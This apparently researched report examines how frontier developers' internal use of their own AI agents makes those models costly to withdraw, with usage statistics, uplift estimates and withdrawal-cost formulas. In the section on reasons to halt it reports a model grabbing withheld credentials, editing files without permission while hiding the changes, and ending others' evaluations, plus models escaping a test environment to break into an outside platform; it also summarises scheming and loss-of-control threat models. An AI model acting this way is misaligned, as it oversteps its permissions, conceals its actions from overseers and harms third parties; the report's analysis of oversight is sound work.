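# How developers' reliance on their own AI models makes those models harder to withdraw

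## What internal deployment is and what withdrawing a model involves

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. They sell access to their models and also use them to write software, run experiments and maintain their computing systems. A developer's use of its own models for its own work is called internal deployment.

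Much of this work goes to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions as a chatbot does. An agent asked to find out why a program crashes and fix it, for example, reads files, edits code, runs commands in a terminal, checks the results and tries again. It can work for hours without a person stepping in, and it can start other agents to handle parts of the job. Because it acts on real systems, it needs accounts and permissions.

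Developers usually use their newest models well before anyone else does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical interval at weeks or months. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its release in 2023. For GPT-5, the only firm figure is the three weeks that outside testers had it, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on April 7. Even then, only a small group of partners got access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

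The reasons for this head start are partly precautionary, since a company has to test a model before selling it, and partly commercial. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour is its own researchers, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market. Keeping the model inside also prevents competitors from using it.

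### How internal use differs from a public product

Customers reach a model through a metered interface that gives it few permissions, and the developer adds filters and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how many of these restrictions can be absent inside the company. Employees may rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, and some of its users may themselves be AI systems.

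Customers who have built products on a model want it to stay the same, which pushes the developer towards numbered releases. Internal models don't face that pressure, and staff can continuously retrain them, copy them and connect them to other systems. Before a developer can remove an internal model completely, it has to work out where the model runs, in which variants, and which other systems call it.

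Customers notice at once when a developer withdraws a public model. Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under a US government order on June 12, 2026, and apologised to customers the same day. When a developer withdraws an internal model, its staff notice, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Customers won't complain about the loss, but they also can't check that the model is gone. For example, the public knows that OpenAI shut down a research prototype after a security incident in July 2026 because OpenAI (2026) added the fact to a post about the incident.

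### How the subject reached the agenda

The International AI Safety Report noted in early 2025 that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which the safety organisation Apollo Research published that April, did the most to make internal deployment a research topic of its own. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study of the European rules, lists the Apollo paper first among works on the topic, and later papers have adopted its definition or disputed it.

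Stix and colleagues observed that companies and lawmakers had focused on release, although the most capable systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies. They examined two dangers. The first is losing control to a system that schemes, or covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, while it does the company's AI research. The second is a concentration of power in the few people who control highly capable systems. They proposed tests before internal use, tiered access for staff, an oversight board with the final say, disclosure to selected government agencies, and joint emergency plans. Newer laws cover internal use only in part.

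One definition of internal deployment covers systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively". They focus on whether a model performs "privileged tasks", such as generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, all of which a publicly sold model can do. This wider definition is better for thinking about withdrawal, because a developer whose training pipeline runs on a model loses that tool when the model is withdrawn, whether or not customers also use it.

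*AI Behind Closed Doors* discusses dependence only briefly. Stix and colleagues warn that governments could become dependent on advanced AI, but they do not treat a developer's reliance on its own model as an obstacle to removing it. The closest they come is a scenario in which a scheming system has copies spread over "thousands of use cases" in the company and among its partners, and the developers may find it extremely difficult to regain control. The difficulty there comes from the system's scheming, but a model used that widely would be hard to remove even if it obeyed every instruction, because thousands of tasks would stop with it. Under their proposals, the board can refuse to let a model into internal use and an emergency plan sets out which measures to take, but they do not consider what the company would lose by taking them. Their account of why companies use new models in-house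 does supply half of the argument that reliance makes withdrawal harder, because an incentive strong enough to bring a model in early is also an incentive to keep it.

### From fewer users to no agents

Withdrawal means removing a model from some or all internal uses after staff or systems have begun to rely on it. An internal halt is a decision to stop internal use, temporarily or permanently, for safety, security or legal reasons. Developers have many options between full use and no use.

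| Step | What the developer takes away | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer users | Access for most staff and most automated systems | The model at full strength, for a small group |
| 2. Fewer permissions | The power to run code, change files or reach the internet | The model as an adviser; people carry out what it suggests |
| 3. A ban on certain uses | Particular kinds of work, such as writing training code or grading other models | All other work, on the same model |
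| 4. Replacement by the predecessor | The newest model | The same tasks, as far as the older model can manage them |
| 5. Removal of a whole class | Every model with a suspect trait in common, such as a level of hacking skill or a source of training data | Agents that run on models outside the class, which may be much weaker |
| 6. Removal of all agents | Every model that acts by itself | People, ordinary software and perhaps a chat window |

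The model that takes over at step 4 or 5 is the fallback model.

Real cases tend to mix the steps. Anthropic applied steps 1 and 2 together before releasing Mythos Preview for general internal use. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), for 24 hours only a small test group had access, and nobody could run the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. After its July incident, OpenAI applied step 2 to part of the company. It paused every run of a frontier model in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, soon restored a narrower route for code execution, and then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. The June order against Anthropic falls between steps 4 and 5, since it removed two models at once but left the rest, including Opus 4.8, which Fortune (2026) described as the latest of the less powerful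 models.

The table orders the steps by how much the developer switches off, from least to most, but later steps are not necessarily more disruptive. If agents write most of a company's code, as Anthropic's chief executive has said they do at Anthropic, taking away their permission to change files (step 2) might disrupt the company more than moving every agent to the previous model (step 4).

It is also not obvious which models a class includes. If a fault came from training data that two generations share, the predecessor is suspect too, and reverting to it may not fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned or compromised model doing research could also poison the training data of its successors. A developer that discovers this late may have to withdraw models that had passed its tests.

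### Stopping use and stopping training

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Pausing training delays the next model but lets people keep using the current ones, whereas withdrawing a model immediately takes away a tool they use.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused both some training and some use of its models, and the two are easy to confuse. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a pause in "some aspects" of training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a fuller account and lists several separate measures. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scores well, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It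 also paused running models with code or internet tools, and it held many workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model with possibly critical hacking skills, until each workload met a new security standard.

In practice, withdrawing or restricting a model can also disrupt training. During reinforcement learning, a model often attempts tasks with real tools, so a ban on code execution stops that training as well. Developers also use agents to monitor training. Charnock and colleagues quote a disclosure by OpenAI that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, "to monitor and debug the training run" for new Codex releases. Without the agent, people would have to do that monitoring, and the company may no longer have enough staff who know how. Pausing a training run, by contrast, doesn't take agents away from the people using them.

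### Why a developer might halt, and why it might not

Three kinds of event could lead a developer to an internal halt: signs of misaligned behaviour, a security breach and a legal order.

Misaligned behaviour is behaviour the developer did not intend. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents of it during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. The model searched the memory of running programs for passwords and keys that the company had deliberately withheld. It changed files it had no permission to change and kept the changes out of the project's history. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it ended every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which was found only through later monitored use. Over the same period, staff had come to use the model broadly, often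 with more permissions and less supervision than they had given its predecessors. Anthropic adjusted the training and judged the risk manageable, adding that it had found the model "very valuable" in early internal use. It is hard to catch problems before reliance sets in when, as here, the evidence for a halt emerges in the same weeks that staff get used to using the model.

After a security breach, a developer has less time to decide whether to withdraw a model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved, cut off researchers' access to it, and tightened controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

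Under a legal order, someone outside the company decides to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the two models. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied. It did not state whether its American staff could keep using the models.

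A developer's dependence on its own model probably matters most when the evidence for withdrawing the model is misaligned behaviour. The signs are often ambiguous, and the developer that judges them would also lose the tool.

No step in withdrawing a model is slow for technical reasons, and revoking access takes minutes, so something else must explain why a developer might be unable or unwilling to do it. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and customers lost access that night. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

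A company would be "unable" to withdraw a model if necessary work would stop without it, either because systems fail when the model does not respond or because nobody on the staff understands the code that agents wrote. It would be "unwilling" if the work could go on, but the company does not want to accept the disadvantage of withdrawing its model while its competitors keep theirs running.

Uplift, which is output with AI help divided by output without it, gives a rough first estimate of how much a developer loses by withdrawing a model. At an uplift of 2, staff produce twice as much with AI, so losing all of it would halve their output. Losing only the newest model reduces output less, because the fallback model also provides some uplift, but moving people, tools and processes across takes some one-off work. The loss can be measured in lab-days, where one lab-day is the whole developer's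 output in one working day with its newest model in use. If output falls by a fifth for ten working days, the developer loses two lab-days, in addition to the transition work.

A developer's dependence on a model is the output it would lose if the model were withdrawn, which can be small even when the model is heavily used. A model might write nearly all of a company's code, but the company would lose little by withdrawing it if the previous model would write almost the same code. The company might still depend on another model for one small job, such as monitoring training runs, because no person or older model there could take it over.

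## How much of developers' work runs on their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures in 2026 on how much their own staff use AI agents. They measure different things, and most of the figures count effort or volume, such as hours of running time or lines of code, because research results are much harder to count. The figures may not hold for other developers, such as Google DeepMind or Meta.

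### Agent use by OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the start of the year, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was above $7,000. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives October figures from a second OpenAI report and their growth since September, which together allow the September values to be calculated.

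| Daily agent use per researcher | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September 2026 (worked out from October's growth) | about $1,500 | about $11,200 |
| October 2026 | $2,400 | $23,000 |

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted curves to OpenAI's spending data. The later figures roughly fit monthly doubling, since the median quadrupled in about two months. It grew a little more slowly between September and October, by 62%.

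OpenAI calculates these dollar amounts by counting the tokens (small pieces of text that models read and write) its researchers use and valuing them at the prices it charges customers. The amounts therefore don't show what OpenAI itself pays. Its staff have no limit on their use, so a researcher may start a $500 job that no outside customer would think worth the money. The total can also rise without more work getting done. OpenAI lists a shift to more expensive models among the possible causes of the October increase, along with changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

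OpenAI's other main measure is running time. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours that agents run and dividing by eight, the hours in a standard workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. Several agents can run at the same time, so a researcher who runs four agents for six hours uses 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays. Until June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total.

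Agent-workdays measure how long agents run, so they don't show that OpenAI now does three times as much research, or four times if human work is included. An agent-hour counts the same whether the agent solves the problem or spends the hour on a wrong idea. Agent-hours also can't be converted into human hours at a fixed rate. An agent might write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, and then need two hours for something a person would see at a glance. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same tasks, agent-workdays would fall by half, although the company would get the same work sooner.

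OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Experiments also need computing power, however quickly someone writes the code for them. In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more of them per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's supply of computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

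The 3.1 is also an average, so a few very heavy users can pull it up. Suppose ten researchers work one day each, and their agents run for 248 hours in total. Nine of them could have used ten agent-hours each and the tenth 158. The real distribution seems to be lopsided. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on June 11 the median OpenAI employee ran agents for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile ran them for about 71 hours a day. These figures cover the whole company and come from two months earlier, so they don't contradict the 3.1, but they suggest the typical employee was far below the average.

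Johnston and colleagues measure an agent's running time by adding up the time it takes to respond. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for a test to finish counts as running for those 20 minutes. They leave out longer gaps because the agent is then usually waiting for its user. They also exclude agents that a script starts automatically, so the study misses some of the use that would be hardest to trace in a withdrawal.

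Running several agents at once has become normal at OpenAI. In the week before June 11, 89.3% of Codex users at the company had at least two agents working at the same time at some point, and 28.6% had five or more. Among Codex users at OpenAI's business customers, 32.6% ran at least two at once. OpenAI reports that the number of researchers running at least four agents simultaneously, counting agents that other agents started, is still rising.

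### Lawyers, recruiters and everyone else

People who aren't programmers now use agents too. Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, compared Codex use among individual customers, business customers and OpenAI's own staff. They used usage logs and had automated classifiers sort the requests by type so that nobody had to read them.

In June, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's staff generated with either Codex or ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. The share was 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individuals. The staff figure shows which of the two tools employees use, but not how much of the company's work AI does. For example, a lawyer who spends all day on the phone, asks Codex one question and doesn't use ChatGPT has a Codex share of 100%.

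*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT remained the default AI tool for OpenAI's staff for months after Codex launched in 2025. By January 2026, engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, but the share in the legal and recruiting departments was close to zero. That share rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI had encouraged the change by running training sessions and collecting feedback, so it was partly company policy. At outside organisations, Codex still accounted for only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens.

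The volume of AI output also grew. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. Some of this growth comes from the switch from chatbots to agents, which also write commands and intermediate steps, so 13 times as many tokens does not mean 13 times as much legal work.

OpenAI's staff have also started to build routines around the agents. Codex users can save a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a recurring task, such as a team's rules for drawing charts. In one week in June, 96.2% of Codex users inside OpenAI used at least one skill, compared with 30.4% of those at business customers. Many of these skills came with the product, but OpenAI's staff used custom ones more than any other group.

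Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical company, because its staff know the models well and pay almost nothing to use them. That limits what the study can show about the wider economy, but this report is about frontier developers like OpenAI.

### How often the agents succeed

How much researchers use agents is a poor guide to how useful the agents are if they often fail. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how often agents complete tasks that researchers give them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. According to EconoTimes, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

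The type of task affects how often agents succeed at least as much as its length does. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The low figure is a bit surprising, since coding is supposed to be what the agents do best. Serving code may be harder to get right because it has to be fast as well as correct, but the cause isn't clear from these figures alone.

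OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask the agents to do. If researchers learned over the summer which tasks the agents can handle, the success rate would go up even with the same model. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder problems, which could lower the rate.

An agent can still be useful on a task it can't finish alone, as long as someone is available to help. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. This helps make sense of the company's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

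### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figures are for the share of its code that Claude writes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports on data that the company released in *When AI builds itself*. The figure in the title is an estimate by Anthropic's leadership that includes scripts and experimental code. Claude's share of the code merged into the company's production codebase was above 80%, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

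In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A model can easily produce many lines of code, and a longer solution isn't necessarily better. Code quality gives less reason to doubt the figure, because the company now rates Claude's code as roughly equal to that of its human engineers, after finding it somewhat worse in late 2025.

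Some of the extra code is work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes, though useful, don't count as four years of work saved.

Epoch AI tried to measure coding output using the public part of OpenAI's code for Codex. It had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours. This method is better than counting lines because it ignores code that contributors wrote and then threw away. But it relies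 on models' estimates of human effort, and it covers only one software product, which may be easier for agents than research code.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is much lower than the share of code Claude writes, as one would expect if people still direct most of the projects for which it writes code. The exact figure depends on what counts as leading.

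### What people still do

OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. It found that use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of use.

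In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI researcher Karel D'Oosterlinck describes how Codex helps him set up an experiment. Codex searches the company's chat channels for relevant discussions, fetches the experimental code that colleagues mention there and picks out the useful changes. It writes up its findings in long notes with links to the sources, then sets up the experiment and chooses many of the hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains. D'Oosterlinck says he couldn't make those choices himself "without much more effort".

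So agents already make many small decisions, and the low figure for planning may understate their influence on OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI measures the categories in tokens. Debugging a program can take millions of tokens, whereas a recommendation to drop one project and start another fits into a paragraph.

There is better evidence that people still make the larger decisions. OpenAI says its staff choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and make any decision to scale up, halt or release a system. At Anthropic, according to The Decoder, the main thing Claude lacks is "research taste", the ability to pick the right problems and recognise dead ends early. Human code review has become a bottleneck there because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

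Anthropic has tested whether this gap is closing. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview suggested a better step in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 six months earlier. Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, the test can't show that the model has better judgement than its researchers overall. It does suggest that newer models are getting better at a kind of work that people still do.

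### Why heavy use is not yet dependence

Almost all of these figures cover agents in general, so they measure how much developers use agents, not how much they depend on a particular model. Measuring that dependence would require knowing how well the previous model could do the same work.

The success rates come closest to showing how much OpenAI would lose by returning to an older model. If that model performed like the company's agents of March, it would complete 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, compared with 46% for the current agents. That would be a serious loss for those tasks. But the March agents also used older supporting software and worked on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

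OpenAI has also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer to this hypothetical question was 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes. But researchers might give up much less to keep the newest model if its predecessor could do nearly the same work.

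## What a developer loses when it withdraws a model

To estimate the cost of a withdrawal, a developer can start with the output it loses each day and multiply by the number of working days the halt lasts. It then adds the transition cost and any delay to its plans that goes beyond the lost output:

cost = daily loss × length of the halt + transition cost + extra delay

Most published estimates of uplift compare working with AI to working without it, but the daily loss depends on the gap between the newest model and the fallback. Measured in lab-days:

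daily loss = 1 − (uplift with the fallback ÷ uplift with the newest model)

If the newest model gives an uplift of 2 and the fallback gives 1.8, the developer loses a tenth of its output each day.

### A worked example

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the uplift from a model that speeds up only part of the work. Take an amount of work that fills one day without AI. AI makes a share s of it k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − s of a day and the faster part now takes s/k, so the uplift is

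U = 1/((1−s) + s/k)

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI speeds up 60% of a developer's work (s = 0.6). The newest model does that part eight times as fast as people would (k = 8), and the fallback does it four times as fast (k = 4). Work that would take a day without AI then takes 0.4 + 0.075 = 0.475 days with the newest model and 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 days with the fallback.

| What staff work with during the halt | Uplift | Daily loss (lab-days) | Loss over 20 working days (lab-days) |
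|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model (no halt) | 2.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback model | 1.82 | 0.136 | 2.7 |
| No AI | 1 | 0.525 | 10.5 |
| No AI, and staff reach only 0.8 of their old output | 0.8 | 0.620 | 12.4 |

The last row covers the possibility that people work more slowly without AI than they did before they had it, for example because they are out of practice.

The fallback is only half as fast as the newest model on the work that AI speeds up, but switching to it cuts the developer's output by just a seventh. With the newest model in use, everyone spends 84% of their time on work that AI doesn't speed up, and the switch doesn't slow that work. That work also limits the uplift to 2.5 when s is 0.6, even with an infinitely fast model.

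The result depends heavily on s, the share of the work that a model speeds up. With the same two speeds, a 20-day halt with the fallback loses 1.4 lab-days if s is 0.4 and 5 lab-days if s is 0.8. The example probably understates the loss, because it gives both models the same s, and a new model often handles tasks that its predecessor can't. If the newest model speeds up 70% of the work and the fallback only 60%, the halt loses 5.9 lab-days, compared with 2.7 if both speed up 60%.

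### Transition and delay

These figures don't include the time lost to switching models. Staff have to restart interrupted jobs, adjust the instructions they wrote for the old model, retest automated tools and find out which tasks the fallback gets wrong. If everyone loses half a working day to this at the start of the halt and another half when the newest model returns, the developer loses one more lab-day. That is a modest addition to the loss from a 20-day halt, but it is more than the loss from a two-day halt, which is only about 0.3 lab-days of output.

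Counting delay as well as lost output can easily count the same loss twice. If the developer loses 2.7 lab-days spread evenly over all its projects, each project finishes about 2.7 working days late, which is the same loss described as a delay. Extra delay arises when an important step has to wait. If the developer trusts only its newest model to monitor a large training run and won't start the run without it, the run slips by the full 20 days, although the company loses much less output than that. But if staff drop only low-priority work during the halt, the next release may not slip at all.

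### What eight times as much code implies

No developer has published values for s and k, but there is some evidence on overall uplift. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier AI models, tried to infer uplift from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff merge per person.

Kwa treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas, experiments and writing. In the simplest version of his model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, uplift equals M to the power β, where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With M at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. He assumes AI helps only with code, which would make this an underestimate.

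Kwa finds that his estimate of the uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other kinds of work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would produce eight times as much of it only if coding had become at least 23 times faster, which would free a lot of time for the rest of their work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend almost all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the same volume. The estimated uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range of substitutability he considers most plausible. It falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code.

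The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central guess is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which would make the real growth in code 4.4 times and the uplift about 2. Some of the extra code may also add little to the research. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a web interface for watching long agent runs. Researchers may also spend more time on code than is good for their research, because working with agents is fun. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

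Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher, but that Kwa has put too much weight on one metric. Rush points out that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, an eightfold rise in code is a real rise of only about 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Rush's figures are guesses too, but they are not extreme, and Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold rise overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic could narrow the dispute by checking how much of its new code is padded or unneeded.

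Kwa's analysis also raises a problem for the worked example. The bottleneck formula assumes that a developer always needs code and other work in the same proportions, so code output can't grow faster than total output. With s at 0.6, code output could grow at most 2.5-fold. If Anthropic's code output has grown eightfold, either most of the extra code is worth little, or staff have moved towards work that agents do well.

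A developer loses more if its staff have shifted their work in this way. Putting the example's inputs into the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 3.48 with the newest model and 2.30 with the fallback. In a 20-day halt, the developer then loses 6.8 lab-days with the fallback, or 14.3 without any AI. Under the bottleneck formula, the loss with the fallback was 2.7 lab-days. Changing one assumption therefore more than doubles the loss, and public data are not yet enough to tell which formula is closer to the truth.

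### What people report about their own work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI helps them. It asked about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and about value, meaning how much more useful work they got done. The median reported gain was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

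The value gain from using a model is a better measure of what the developer would lose by withdrawing it than the speed gain is. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of the three days it would have taken by hand. The speed gain is large, but without the agent the researcher would probably have skipped the dashboard, and the project would hardly have suffered.

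There are good reasons to distrust even the value figures. In METR's early-2025 trial, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Of all the groups in the survey, METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains, possibly because they knew about that result. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

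In an early-2025 trial that is now mainly of historical interest, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. It found that AI made them about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) reported in February that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much.

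Self-reports by a developer's staff have similar problems. According to Kwa, staff in a March 2026 Anthropic survey reported a median fourfold gain in output. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

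### Faster staff and faster research

To make better models, a developer needs computing power for experiments as well as staff, and it keeps that computing power when it withdraws a model. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research equals labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5. This may be why Anthropic could state in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace while Kwa's estimate of its researchers' uplift was above 2.

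The same rule lowers the estimated loss from a withdrawal. In the worked example, staff output falls to 86% with the fallback. If computing power stays the same, research falls only to 92%, and the 20-day halt sets research back about 1.5 days instead of 2.7.

The most direct outside evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95%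 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

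Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the unpublished version of its report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. Estimates also seem to depend on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the rise from an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9 to including recent internal models.

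By a rough calculation from METR's two main figures, Anthropic's progress would slow by about 38% without any AI. Its current rate is 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, the rate without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one. Over 20 working days, the company would lose between seven and eight days of progress. It would lose less if it could fall back on the older model.

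Even this estimate may be too high. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for that growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%, and the same calculation then gives a loss of less than a quarter of Anthropic's progress. But without AI, people might not be able to prepare experiments fast enough to use all the extra computing power, and the company would then lose more than AI's own share.

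### Why estimates of labour uplift reach 10

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from the same METR assessment but estimates a far larger uplift for researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She reasons that models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If AI helps only with the methods, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.

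She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the faster pace uses up the easy ones sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which is consistent with her figure, though self-reports should be treated with caution here, as elsewhere.

Cotra's figure and Kwa's 2.5 conflict less than they seem to. Kwa used code data from the second quarter of 2026 and counted only help with coding, whereas Cotra was writing about all research labour in November. Cotra's method is also very sensitive to its starting point, because squaring turns 2 into 4 but 3 into 9. Kwa's estimate rests on fewer uncertain steps, although the code data may be misleading.

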